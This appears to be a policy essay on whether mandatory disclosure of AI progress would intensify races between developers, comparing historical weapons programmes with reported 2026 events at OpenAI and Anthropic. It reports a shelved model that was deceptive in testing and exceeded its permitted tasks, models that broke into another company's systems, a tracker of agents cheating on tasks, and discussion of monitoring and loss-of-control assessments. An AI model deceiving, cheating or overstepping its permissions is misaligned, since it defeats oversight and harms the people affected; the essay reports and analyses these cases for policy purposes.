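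**South Africa.** South Africa developed nuclear weapons from 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed. It completed its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, then dismantled them all. When South Africa refused to let inspectors into its reactors, the United States became suspicious and cut off exports of nuclear fuel, but other countries did not start weapons programs in response.

Emery-Xu and colleagues credit secrecy with preventing a race over South Africa's nuclear weapons program. But the rivals they name are the two superpowers, which already had thousands of nuclear weapons and had no need to catch up. It is also hard to see why the paper classes the gap between South Africa and the superpowers as small. The paper describes South Africa's first weapon as thermonuclear, but it was a much simpler fission bomb.

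### Fear of a German bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb project during the Second World War without knowing how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act, and in 1947 *Newsweek* quoted him as regretting this because Germany had failed to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Einstein wrote this to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died in 1945. This is the clearest case of a race against a lead that did not exist, and better information about Germany's progress might have prevented or slowed the race.

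The Manhattan Project also involved a choice between safety and speed. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was very unlikely, but some members, including Teller, remained worried until the first nuclear test, Trinity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about Germany helps explain why the government favored speed. That may be true of the Manhattan Project's early years, but the Trinity test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States was at war only with Japan, and the project had enough momentum to continue without a German rival. A company that learned its closest rival had dropped out might also continue at full speed.

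The wartime project also shows how voluntary openness can disappear as a technology gets closer to working. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb began to seem achievable, American scientists began to conceal their work. If AI companies behave the same way, they will stop volunteering news of their progress around the time the public most wants it, which is when a legal duty to disclose would matter most.

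Secrecy did not make the Manhattan Project or the Soviet biological weapons program careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that scientists in both programs put performance ahead of safety, partly because they feared their rivals would catch up. The Soviet program was so secret that most maps left out some of the cities where it had laboratories, and one of its laboratories caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

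### Which features carry over to AI

The evidence that competition reduces care comes mainly from structural biology. It probably applies to AI, because AI developers choose when to stop testing, just as biologists choose when to stop working on a structure, and more time usually means better tests. Competing scientists rushed even though anyone can look up a structure's quality in a public archive, so publishing safety test results might not be enough to stop developers from rushing the tests. Later users can at least use the quality scores to see which structures they should not rely on, and customers could use published safety results in the same way.

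Scientists' mistakes are easier to repair than a catastrophe caused by a rushed AI system would be, because building a better system later would not undo the harm. Other teams eventually produced better versions of many rushed structures and closed about three quarters of the quality gap, although the first improvement took three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

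In both cases where disclosure coincided with more careful or less wasteful work, those who disclosed also gained some protection. Biologists who announced their crystals could expect others to stay away, and inventors who published their applications could expect a patent. Neither arrangement transfers easily to AI. Giving one company the exclusive right to develop a capability would remove its reason to hurry, but would also give it enormous power, and foreign rivals could ignore the rule.

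Timing also limits the comparison with patents. A patent application becomes public 18 months after filing, when its owner has usually moved on to newer work. An AI company that reported its status after the same delay would tell rivals little about its current position. Most proposals for AI would require much faster reports, which would be more useful to the public but would also alarm competitors more.

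Like AI development, the weapons races had large stakes and a few powerful competitors who distrusted each other. But the competing governments had no regulator above them. A disclosure law could require American companies to let an auditor check their claims, which would prevent a repeat of Khrushchev's bluff among the companies it covers. The law could not do this for a company in China unless the Chinese government agreed.

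The reaction to Sputnik also came from a government, which could order a faster program and pay for it. Studies of scientists and inventors don't cover this kind of response. If an American company announced that AI now did most of its research, its competitors might already have guessed, but the news could still surprise political leaders in other countries. Those leaders might then fund a race that their own companies could not afford.

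## How AI developers respond to news of rivals

AI companies already react to news about each other, and their reactions are the closest available evidence of what a disclosure law would do. This evidence is hard to interpret because companies rarely explain why they shortened a test or delayed a model, and because most of the news they react to is a rival's new product, when they can lose customers to it.

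### What rivals can already find out

Released models reveal a lot to competitors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a recurring cycle in which a leading lab deploys an impressive new model and other labs identify the key advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. OpenAI similarly predicts in a cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking ability will not stay with a few American labs for long. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

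Employees also carry knowledge from one company to another. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements. In 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its new superintelligence lab. Such recruits must keep their former employer's trade secrets, but they still know roughly how far its work had progressed when they left.

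Leaks sometimes reveal unreleased models. Leaked information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, indicated that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger and more capable than the company's Opus line.

Companies also announce some internal milestones. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI explained that a model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The announcement was much like the notice a disclosure law might require, since it reported a capability threshold without describing any techniques.

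### The gap between internal and released models

Rivals know least about a company's unreleased models. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, covered three such models. According to The Indian Express, they finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The first had therefore gone more than three months without a public release.

A competitor that compares itself with released models will underestimate how far behind it is. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, the company estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If a leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a rival that believes it is four months behind is actually about seven months behind. Disclosure would correct that mistake, and the news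 might discourage the rival or persuade its investors to spend more.

Released models can also hide an acceleration like the one METR found. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could mistake Mythos for a single jump in otherwise steady progress.

However, a careful reader could have learned much of this from earlier documents. In June, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a similar figure to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done. Standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa said that this was a personal opinion and that others at METR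 disagreed.

Anthropic then published its own estimates of how fast its models were improving. It has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company stated in its August risk report that its models had not reached that threshold. It published later estimates in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks.

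| Published in 2026 | Evidence | Estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | Kwa's calculation from code output | Each researcher's output more than doubled |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than two years of progress in one |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times as fast |
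| November 5 | METR's investigation | About twice as fast, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times |

The first row measures researchers' output and the other rows measure how fast models improve, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a rival that had already read the system cards would have learned little new from METR's headline number.

Many informed outsiders were still surprised. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Competing developers were probably less surprised, because they can measure how much AI speeds up their own research and assume that a company with similar models is getting a similar benefit.

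### Figures that mislead rivals

The same progress can look alarming or modest depending on the measure. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Code output had risen eightfold, and benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. A competitor that saw only the first figure might think Anthropic was moving much faster than if it had seen only the last.

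Anthropic's public documents have both overstated and understated its progress. The company cautioned that the eightfold rise in code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity (Anthropic). But METR found that the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic published the code figure days after filing to sell shares to the public, when investors were an obvious audience.

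Outside reviewers can correct some of these errors. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a staff survey. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

A disclosure duty would largely make competitors' information about each other more precise and reliable. That could reassure a company that had overestimated its rival, or alarm one that had dismissed its rival's announcements as marketing.

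### What Anthropic chose to hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The public version kept METR's main conclusions about the speedup and AI's part in it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

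In effect, Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the company's status but not its methods. It evidently considered the methods more useful to rivals. McCandlish also called them commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive. Because of the redactions, the public cannot check some of METR's conclusions and has to rely on its judgment.

Even the published conclusions could encourage a competitor. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but warned that it might have missed some. A rival's managers could use this to argue for spending more on research automation. Bimpikis and colleagues model the same kind of encouragement, where news that a goal is possible keeps a trailing competitor working.

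### Would rivals race flat out anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. In 2025, he wrote that rivals would probably race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which the US government hid from Congress but failed to hide from the Soviet Union.

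If Kokotajlo is right, disclosure does little harm because rivals either know the news already or have no spare capacity to respond. Secrecy would then mainly keep the public uninformed.

Kokotajlo was defending a proposal that included much more than milestone notices. Companies would publish their most relevant internal metrics and let employees describe how they use AI internally. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to internal models so that the researchers could look for dangerous behavior and work on alignment.

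One critic replied that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so information that a foreign intelligence service already has could still be new to an American competitor. The critic thought these measures could speed up rivals considerably by showing them which research directions work, helping them raise very large investments, and letting them train their own models on the leader's outputs.

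A notice stating only that a developer had reached a milestone would give rivals no model outputs and little information about research directions. It could still help a rival raise money, since investors might accept a competitor's progress as a reason for a bigger budget.

Another participant argued that the critic had explained why a company would not want to publish alone, but not what would happen if every company had to. On this view, the main question is whether an American developer would spend more on safety if its domestic rivals were further behind. Any such benefit has to be weighed against what disclosure could achieve by involving people outside the industry. This participant also suspected that AI researchers and investors basically know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because they lack a credible source. If so, the public would learn much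 more from a disclosure law than competitors would.

The critic was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would probably increase safety spending, but saw a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would reduce it. The critic also worried about which companies would lose most from disclosure. Ideally, information would flow from reckless developers to careful ones. But companies that spend heavily on secrecy may also spend heavily on safety, in which case mandatory disclosure would most hurt the careful developers one would want in the lead.

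Neither side had data on how companies respond. The dispute depends on whether developers can go faster and whether they do so by cutting safety work. Several public cases are relevant to these questions.

### Google after ChatGPT

The best-known case of a developer hurrying in response to a rival is Google's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely. In December 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The next month, the newspaper described a company presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and create a "green lane" to speed up reviews of potential harms.

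Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that some of Google's reviewers had concluded that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and that the head of AI governance had overruled them. The governance head replied that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and had approved a limited, experimental launch with additional safeguards.

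This is fairly strong evidence that competition can weaken safety reviews at a large company, but weaker evidence about the effects of disclosure. Google already knew how to build such a system, so what it mainly learned from ChatGPT was how many people wanted one. ChatGPT also directly threatened Google's search business. If OpenAI had announced a capable chatbot without releasing it, Google would have had much less reason to hurry.

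### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous capabilities, down from months for earlier models. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

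Calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing, because automated tests can cover more cases in a day than people can. But automation helps less with failures that nobody has written a test for, and people need time to find those. The report therefore supports the last step in the argument about racing, that developers move faster by doing less safety work, but it does not show how much protection was lost.

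It also doesn't show what part news of rivals played. By 2025, OpenAI was competing with several companies that released models every few months, and it would have lost sales and attention by releasing late. No single announcement by a rival explains the change.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have stated in advance that a rival's conduct could change their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision of the company's rules for severe risks. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to:

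- confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level than the rival's.

Critics of this clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks (Fortune, 2025).

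The rationale for the clause is that if a dangerous capability is already available without safeguards, a second company adds little danger by loosening its own. This may hold for information that anyone can now get from the first model, but it holds less well for a model that could cause harm on its own initiative, because each additional unsafe system could fail in a different way.

The last condition limits how far standards could fall. If every developer had the same clause and followed it, none could be the first to release a model without adequate safeguards or drop to the level of a rival that did. The danger is that a developer without the clause could release such a model and lead all the others to lower their standards. OpenAI's managers would decide whether the conditions were met. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's framework lets company leaders reject its advice,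 subject to oversight by a board committee.

A notice that a rival had reached a milestone internally would not activate OpenAI's clause, which requires a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was broader, saying the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. A public milestone notice could have served as evidence of this. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

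Both versions also depend on the developer knowing what safeguards its rival has. A law that required companies to report their capabilities but not their safeguards would give rivals only the alarming information.

OpenAI's clause may change soon. In May 2026, the company still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

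In June 2026, Anthropic made a different kind of conditional statement, saying it would slow or pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Tom's Hardware reports. It argued that one company stopping alone would change who was leading but have no wider benefit. Under this position, news of rivals' restraint would be a reason for Anthropic to slow down. The statement fits the models in which rivals watch each other over time, but it commits Anthropic to little while no method exists for verifying such a pause.

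### Developers that held back

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has repeatedly accepted delays for safety, while news of its rivals' progress was plentiful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, in addition to the two-week pause after the July security incident, the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It would first run smaller experiments to check the model's behavior and its own safeguards. Many other tasks involving Astra also remained paused until they could meet new security standards, with safety research given priority in resuming.

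Some of these measures use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity. Without the monitoring, OpenAI could run about 20 percent more of that activity on the same chips. That is a bigger temptation to cut safety measures than the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic devoted to safety work in July, although the saving would apply only to monitored tasks.

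In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

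The decision shows that a company near the front of the race can give up a release, but several things made this one easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it already had a new flagship to sell. The model's faults would also have bothered customers, who want an agent to stay within its instructions and report honestly on its work. OpenAI would have had less commercial reason to cancel a release as a precaution against a rare disaster. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, which may matter more than sales in a race to automate research.

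In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's new requirements were slowing its releases. The company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use, and stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It also requires a safety review at each stage of development before the next can begin.

These steps show that OpenAI could still add safety work despite competition. However, it took them after its own models had broken into another company's systems and failed its tests, not in response to news of a rival. They are therefore not direct evidence of how it would respond to such news.

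They also weaken Kokotajlo's argument that rivals are racing as fast as they can. A company that has paused its largest training run could restart it, and one that is waiting for more safety evidence could stop waiting. Anthropic, which delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, could also speed up. Developers that are holding back have more room to speed up if a rival's announcement alarms them, so disclosure may be riskier during a period of restraint than during an all-out race. But companies also have the greatest need during such a period to see that their rivals are not pulling ahead.

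### Rankings that make care visible

News about rivals can also concern how safe their AI models are. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent.

A ranking like this could turn some safety work into a competitive advantage. A business choosing an agent to handle its accounts can see which one is less likely to falsify a result, so a developer that spent another month correcting such behavior would have evidence of the improvement to show customers. Journalists and prospective employees can read the same table. The pressure would fall mainly on companies with poor scores, which would learn their position from a source their competitors do not control.

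The tracker is too new to show whether developers respond to it. If they do, they might train their models to pass its 25 scenarios without making them more honest elsewhere. The tracker also measures behavior that occurs often enough to be counted, so it would give developers little incentive to take precautions against rare catastrophes or to securely handle models that nobody outside the company can test.

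METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a more demanding kind of public comparison. It asks developers for evidence on three matters inside the company: whether its AI systems are misaligned, whether they could cause serious harm unnoticed, and how much they are speeding up research. Only the third concerns progress. If companies published all three, a rival that learned it was behind would also learn how much control the leader had over its systems.

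### Separating news from lost customers

In both cases where developers reportedly cut safety work, rivals were releasing products. A product release shows something about the maker's ability, but it also takes customers from competitors and attracts investors and press coverage. Any of these other effects could make a company hurry even if it learned nothing new about its rival's progress. The Google and OpenAI cases therefore probably overstate how much a milestone notice alone would make developers hurry.

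A notice that a rival had automated most of its research could be an exception. It might frighten managers more than any product, because it would suggest that the rival's lead was about to grow. A company may win back customers it lost to a better chatbot, but it may never catch up if it falls far behind in research automation.

A cleaner test would use cases where a developer announced a model without releasing it, and there were a few in 2026. In April, Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general release as a precaution, but OpenAI still released GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual hacking tasks, and it appeared only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a full cyberattack.

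That case does not show that the news about Mythos made OpenAI hurry, since GPT-5.5 must have been well advanced by then. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, it showed caution but also told rivals that it had a very powerful model.

OpenAI disclosed Astra's possible hacking ability on August 7 and its automated research intern on September 6. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Later that year, OpenAI said it would work with other labs on shared standards and advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

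Companies discussed a slowdown after a run of milestone announcements, but the break-ins by AI agents that summer were an obvious reason to call for caution whatever rivals had announced. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a company will do. METR found that Anthropic's progress remained about twice as fast as a year earlier during the weeks when Amodei was calling for restraint. This shows how far a company's pace can differ from its public position, though the acceleration had begun long before OpenAI's news and so was not a reaction to it.

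Researchers could learn more from internal records than from these episodes. For each model, they would need the date training finished, the hours of testing, the checks that managers waived, and the release date. They could then compare the weeks after a rival launched a product with the weeks after a rival only announced progress. If testing shrank after launches but not after announcements, lost customers would be the likelier cause of the reduction. METR's dates for Anthropic's three internal models provide one of these items for one company, and the rest remain private.

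## How a disclosure rule could avoid speeding up the race

A disclosure law worsens a race only if rivals learn something new from it, change their view of their position, and speed up by cutting back on safety work. Legislators can try to prevent any of these steps. How much rivals learn depends on what companies must report, to whom, and how soon. What a company must do after reporting affects whether rivals gain anything by hurrying.

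### What companies report

Safety measures are the disclosures least likely to provoke rivals into racing. A rival that reads how a company tests and guards its models learns little about how far ahead the company is, and may learn that nobody is undercutting it on safety. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. It also says that pausing its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". A company in that position can easily suspect that its rivals are not making similar sacrifices.

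The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would limit legal duties mostly to this kind of information. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, sort what companies could disclose into five categories:

- the general science of AI progress
- AI's ability to automate particular research tasks
- each company's progress toward automating its own research
- how each company manages the risks of automation, and any incidents
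- the documents that set out how a company's models should behave

They want companies to publish most of this, but want Congress to legislate only on risk management, incidents, the behavior documents and whistleblower protections. Disclosing a company's progress toward automation would stay voluntary. They think publication would do little competitive harm, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know the general science already. They also think the public's interest in each company's progress outweighs commercial concerns.

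One of the institute's criteria is that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. Voluntary status disclosure could fail to meet it, because a company that publishes its progress reveals its position to rivals but learns nothing from those that stay silent, and the silent companies may be the less careful ones. Requiring every company to disclose would be fairer in this respect, but a careful leader would lose the benefit of a hidden lead, so neither approach clearly meets the criterion.

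In practice, safety reports and status reports overlap. Fist and colleagues describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026 that would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This counts as an incident under the bill, but it is also a capability milestone. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is closer to the state laws. It would require confidential summaries of risks from internal use and incident reports within 72 hours.

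Companies could also report how they use their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log its computing jobs and publish the share that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share is 66 percent for a company that is not pacing itself and 20 percent for one that is. Publishing the share would show rivals whether a company is limiting its capabilities research, which a milestone notice cannot do, and would reveal little about how capable its models are.

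The figure is useful only if rivals believe it. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error around 6 percent. Companies would also argue about what counts as capabilities research, especially when an experiment improves both capability and safety.

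Methods are the most dangerous thing to disclose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They follow by training on the outputs of American models, adopting techniques that others have already proved, and picking up ideas from blog posts and gossip. A law that required companies to publish their methods would make this easier. Fist and colleagues would like a return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of its GPT-3 model, but even they would keep some recent breakthroughs out of public reports.

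### Who receives the reports

If only a regulator reads a report, rivals learn nothing from it unless it leaks. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the safety organization Apollo Research wants the government to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI research. However, a regulator who receives only what a company sends depends on the company's choice of evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive proposes to put outsiders inside the companies as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines federal legislation with five elements. As Common Dreams and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe them:

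1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, test models and audit companies. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
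5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators. This comes close to making safety information public while limiting who sees information about development status.

An evaluator inside the company can see a milestone when it happens and look at evidence the company would have left out. Amodei conceded the need for this in an earlier essay. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Amodei, quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

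So far, companies have not given evaluators all the access that "employee-like access" suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect. A law could settle what evaluators may see, but companies would still worry about evaluators later working for a competitor.

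Confidentiality has other drawbacks. Legislators, customers and employees cannot press for restraint over a development they have not heard about, so secrecy removes one of the main ways disclosure could slow a race. Outside researchers also cannot check the regulator's conclusions. Secrecy makes the reports valuable to anyone who can obtain them, and a leak might alarm rivals more than publication would, because they could learn that a company had crossed a threshold without learning what safeguards it had in place.

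Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. An article in Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, argues that Anthropic's investors, founders and associates built or funded the organizations that would do the auditing, so the law would give the company power over its competitors. The article relies heavily on gossip and personal connections. But few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model, and many qualified evaluators have worked with a developer or taken money from its funders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the simpler objection that Amodei runs the company currently winning the race and should not set the race's rules.

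Fist and colleagues' criteria also include avoiding the creation of a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A regulator could publish the evaluators' funding and past employers without revealing anything about a model. Publishing each decision to block a model would be harder, because it would show that the company had passed a threshold. Yearly totals would reveal less, although with only five or six companies under the rule, rivals could probably guess which companies were blocked.

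### When companies report

An immediate public notice gives rivals the most time to react, but also the best chance of noticing that someone has broken away from an agreed pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if rivals notice this quickly. Delaying the notice makes it both less alarming and less useful, because rivals learn of the milestone later.

The effect of delaying disclosure depends on how fast companies replace their internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, identifies three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. With a 90-day delay, a public notice about the August model would have appeared in November. By then Anthropic had the September model and either had the November model or was about to have it. A rival that took the notice as current would have underestimated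 Anthropic's lead.

The delay would make no difference to rivals of a company that releases its models quickly. For example, a notice due 90 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview would probably have come after the company's own announcement.

A disclosure rule can require reports on a fixed schedule or when a company crosses a threshold. Companies file quarterly reports whether or not anything has happened, so a filing alone doesn't reveal that a company has reached a milestone. But a company that crosses a threshold the day after filing can wait until the next quarter to report it. A report triggered by the threshold avoids that gap, but a company that does its own measuring can delay the result that triggers the report.

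### What a report leads to

A report without consequences cannot stop a frightened rival from cutting safety work. A law could also require an audit, a safety case or a pause once a company reaches a milestone. Reaching the milestone would then require safety work, and rivals would know that they would face the same requirement.

The 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposal could calm a race. Suppose a leader finishes a powerful research model on January 1 and its rival reaches the same level on July 1. With a 90-day wait, the leader can start using its model to build better ones on April 1, and the rival on September 29. The leader keeps its six-month lead but cannot use the model to extend it during the first three months. A rival that hears about the model on January 1 therefore has less reason to panic.

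However, the rival can keep working while the leader waits, so the gap shrinks for a time. A company three months behind would catch up just as the leader's wait ended, and that prospect might lead it to speed up. But it would then have to wait too, which limits what it could gain.

The wait would not apply to a company in China. Hot Air argues that a law covering only American labs cannot control the pace of frontier development. ChinaTalk is more optimistic because Chinese developers depend on new American models to learn from. If copying gives them about six months of progress, and American companies hold back their releases for another six months, the real gap may hardly change. But that argument concerns delayed releases, whereas Amodei's waiting period restricts research use and would let a company release a model to the public during the wait. Chinese developers could then learn from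 the model while its maker could not use it to build a successor.

Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company can audit this wait, because Anthropic decides when it starts and which work is exempt as safety research. The post makes the same complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, but it accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had told investors about one in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

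Consequences also give companies a reason to hide what they have achieved. A company that might otherwise exaggerate its progress to attract investors would prefer to conclude that it had fallen short of a threshold if crossing it meant a three-month wait. Thezvi worries that companies could easily game required risk reports, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Stronger consequences therefore make it more important that someone other than the company measures its progress.

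### Choosing a measure

Computing power is the easiest trigger to check, and the state laws use it. But in December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. If those totals count everything the state laws count, most of the models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

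Hot Air published the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had circulated sample legislation with a compute threshold of 10^25. It argued that the law would cover smaller companies, because real frontier models take about 10^27. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that frontier models need less than that. A low threshold could still burden small developers, but a revenue test like the one in the state laws would exempt many of them.

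In November, Pachocki at OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. The measure describes pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

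In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's loss scores going back several years. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. These small changes came with large jumps in ability. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

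Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits of this kind in OpenAI's November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company did not.

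Perplexity is attractive as a status disclosure because a single number can show how good a company's base model is without revealing how the company built it. Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

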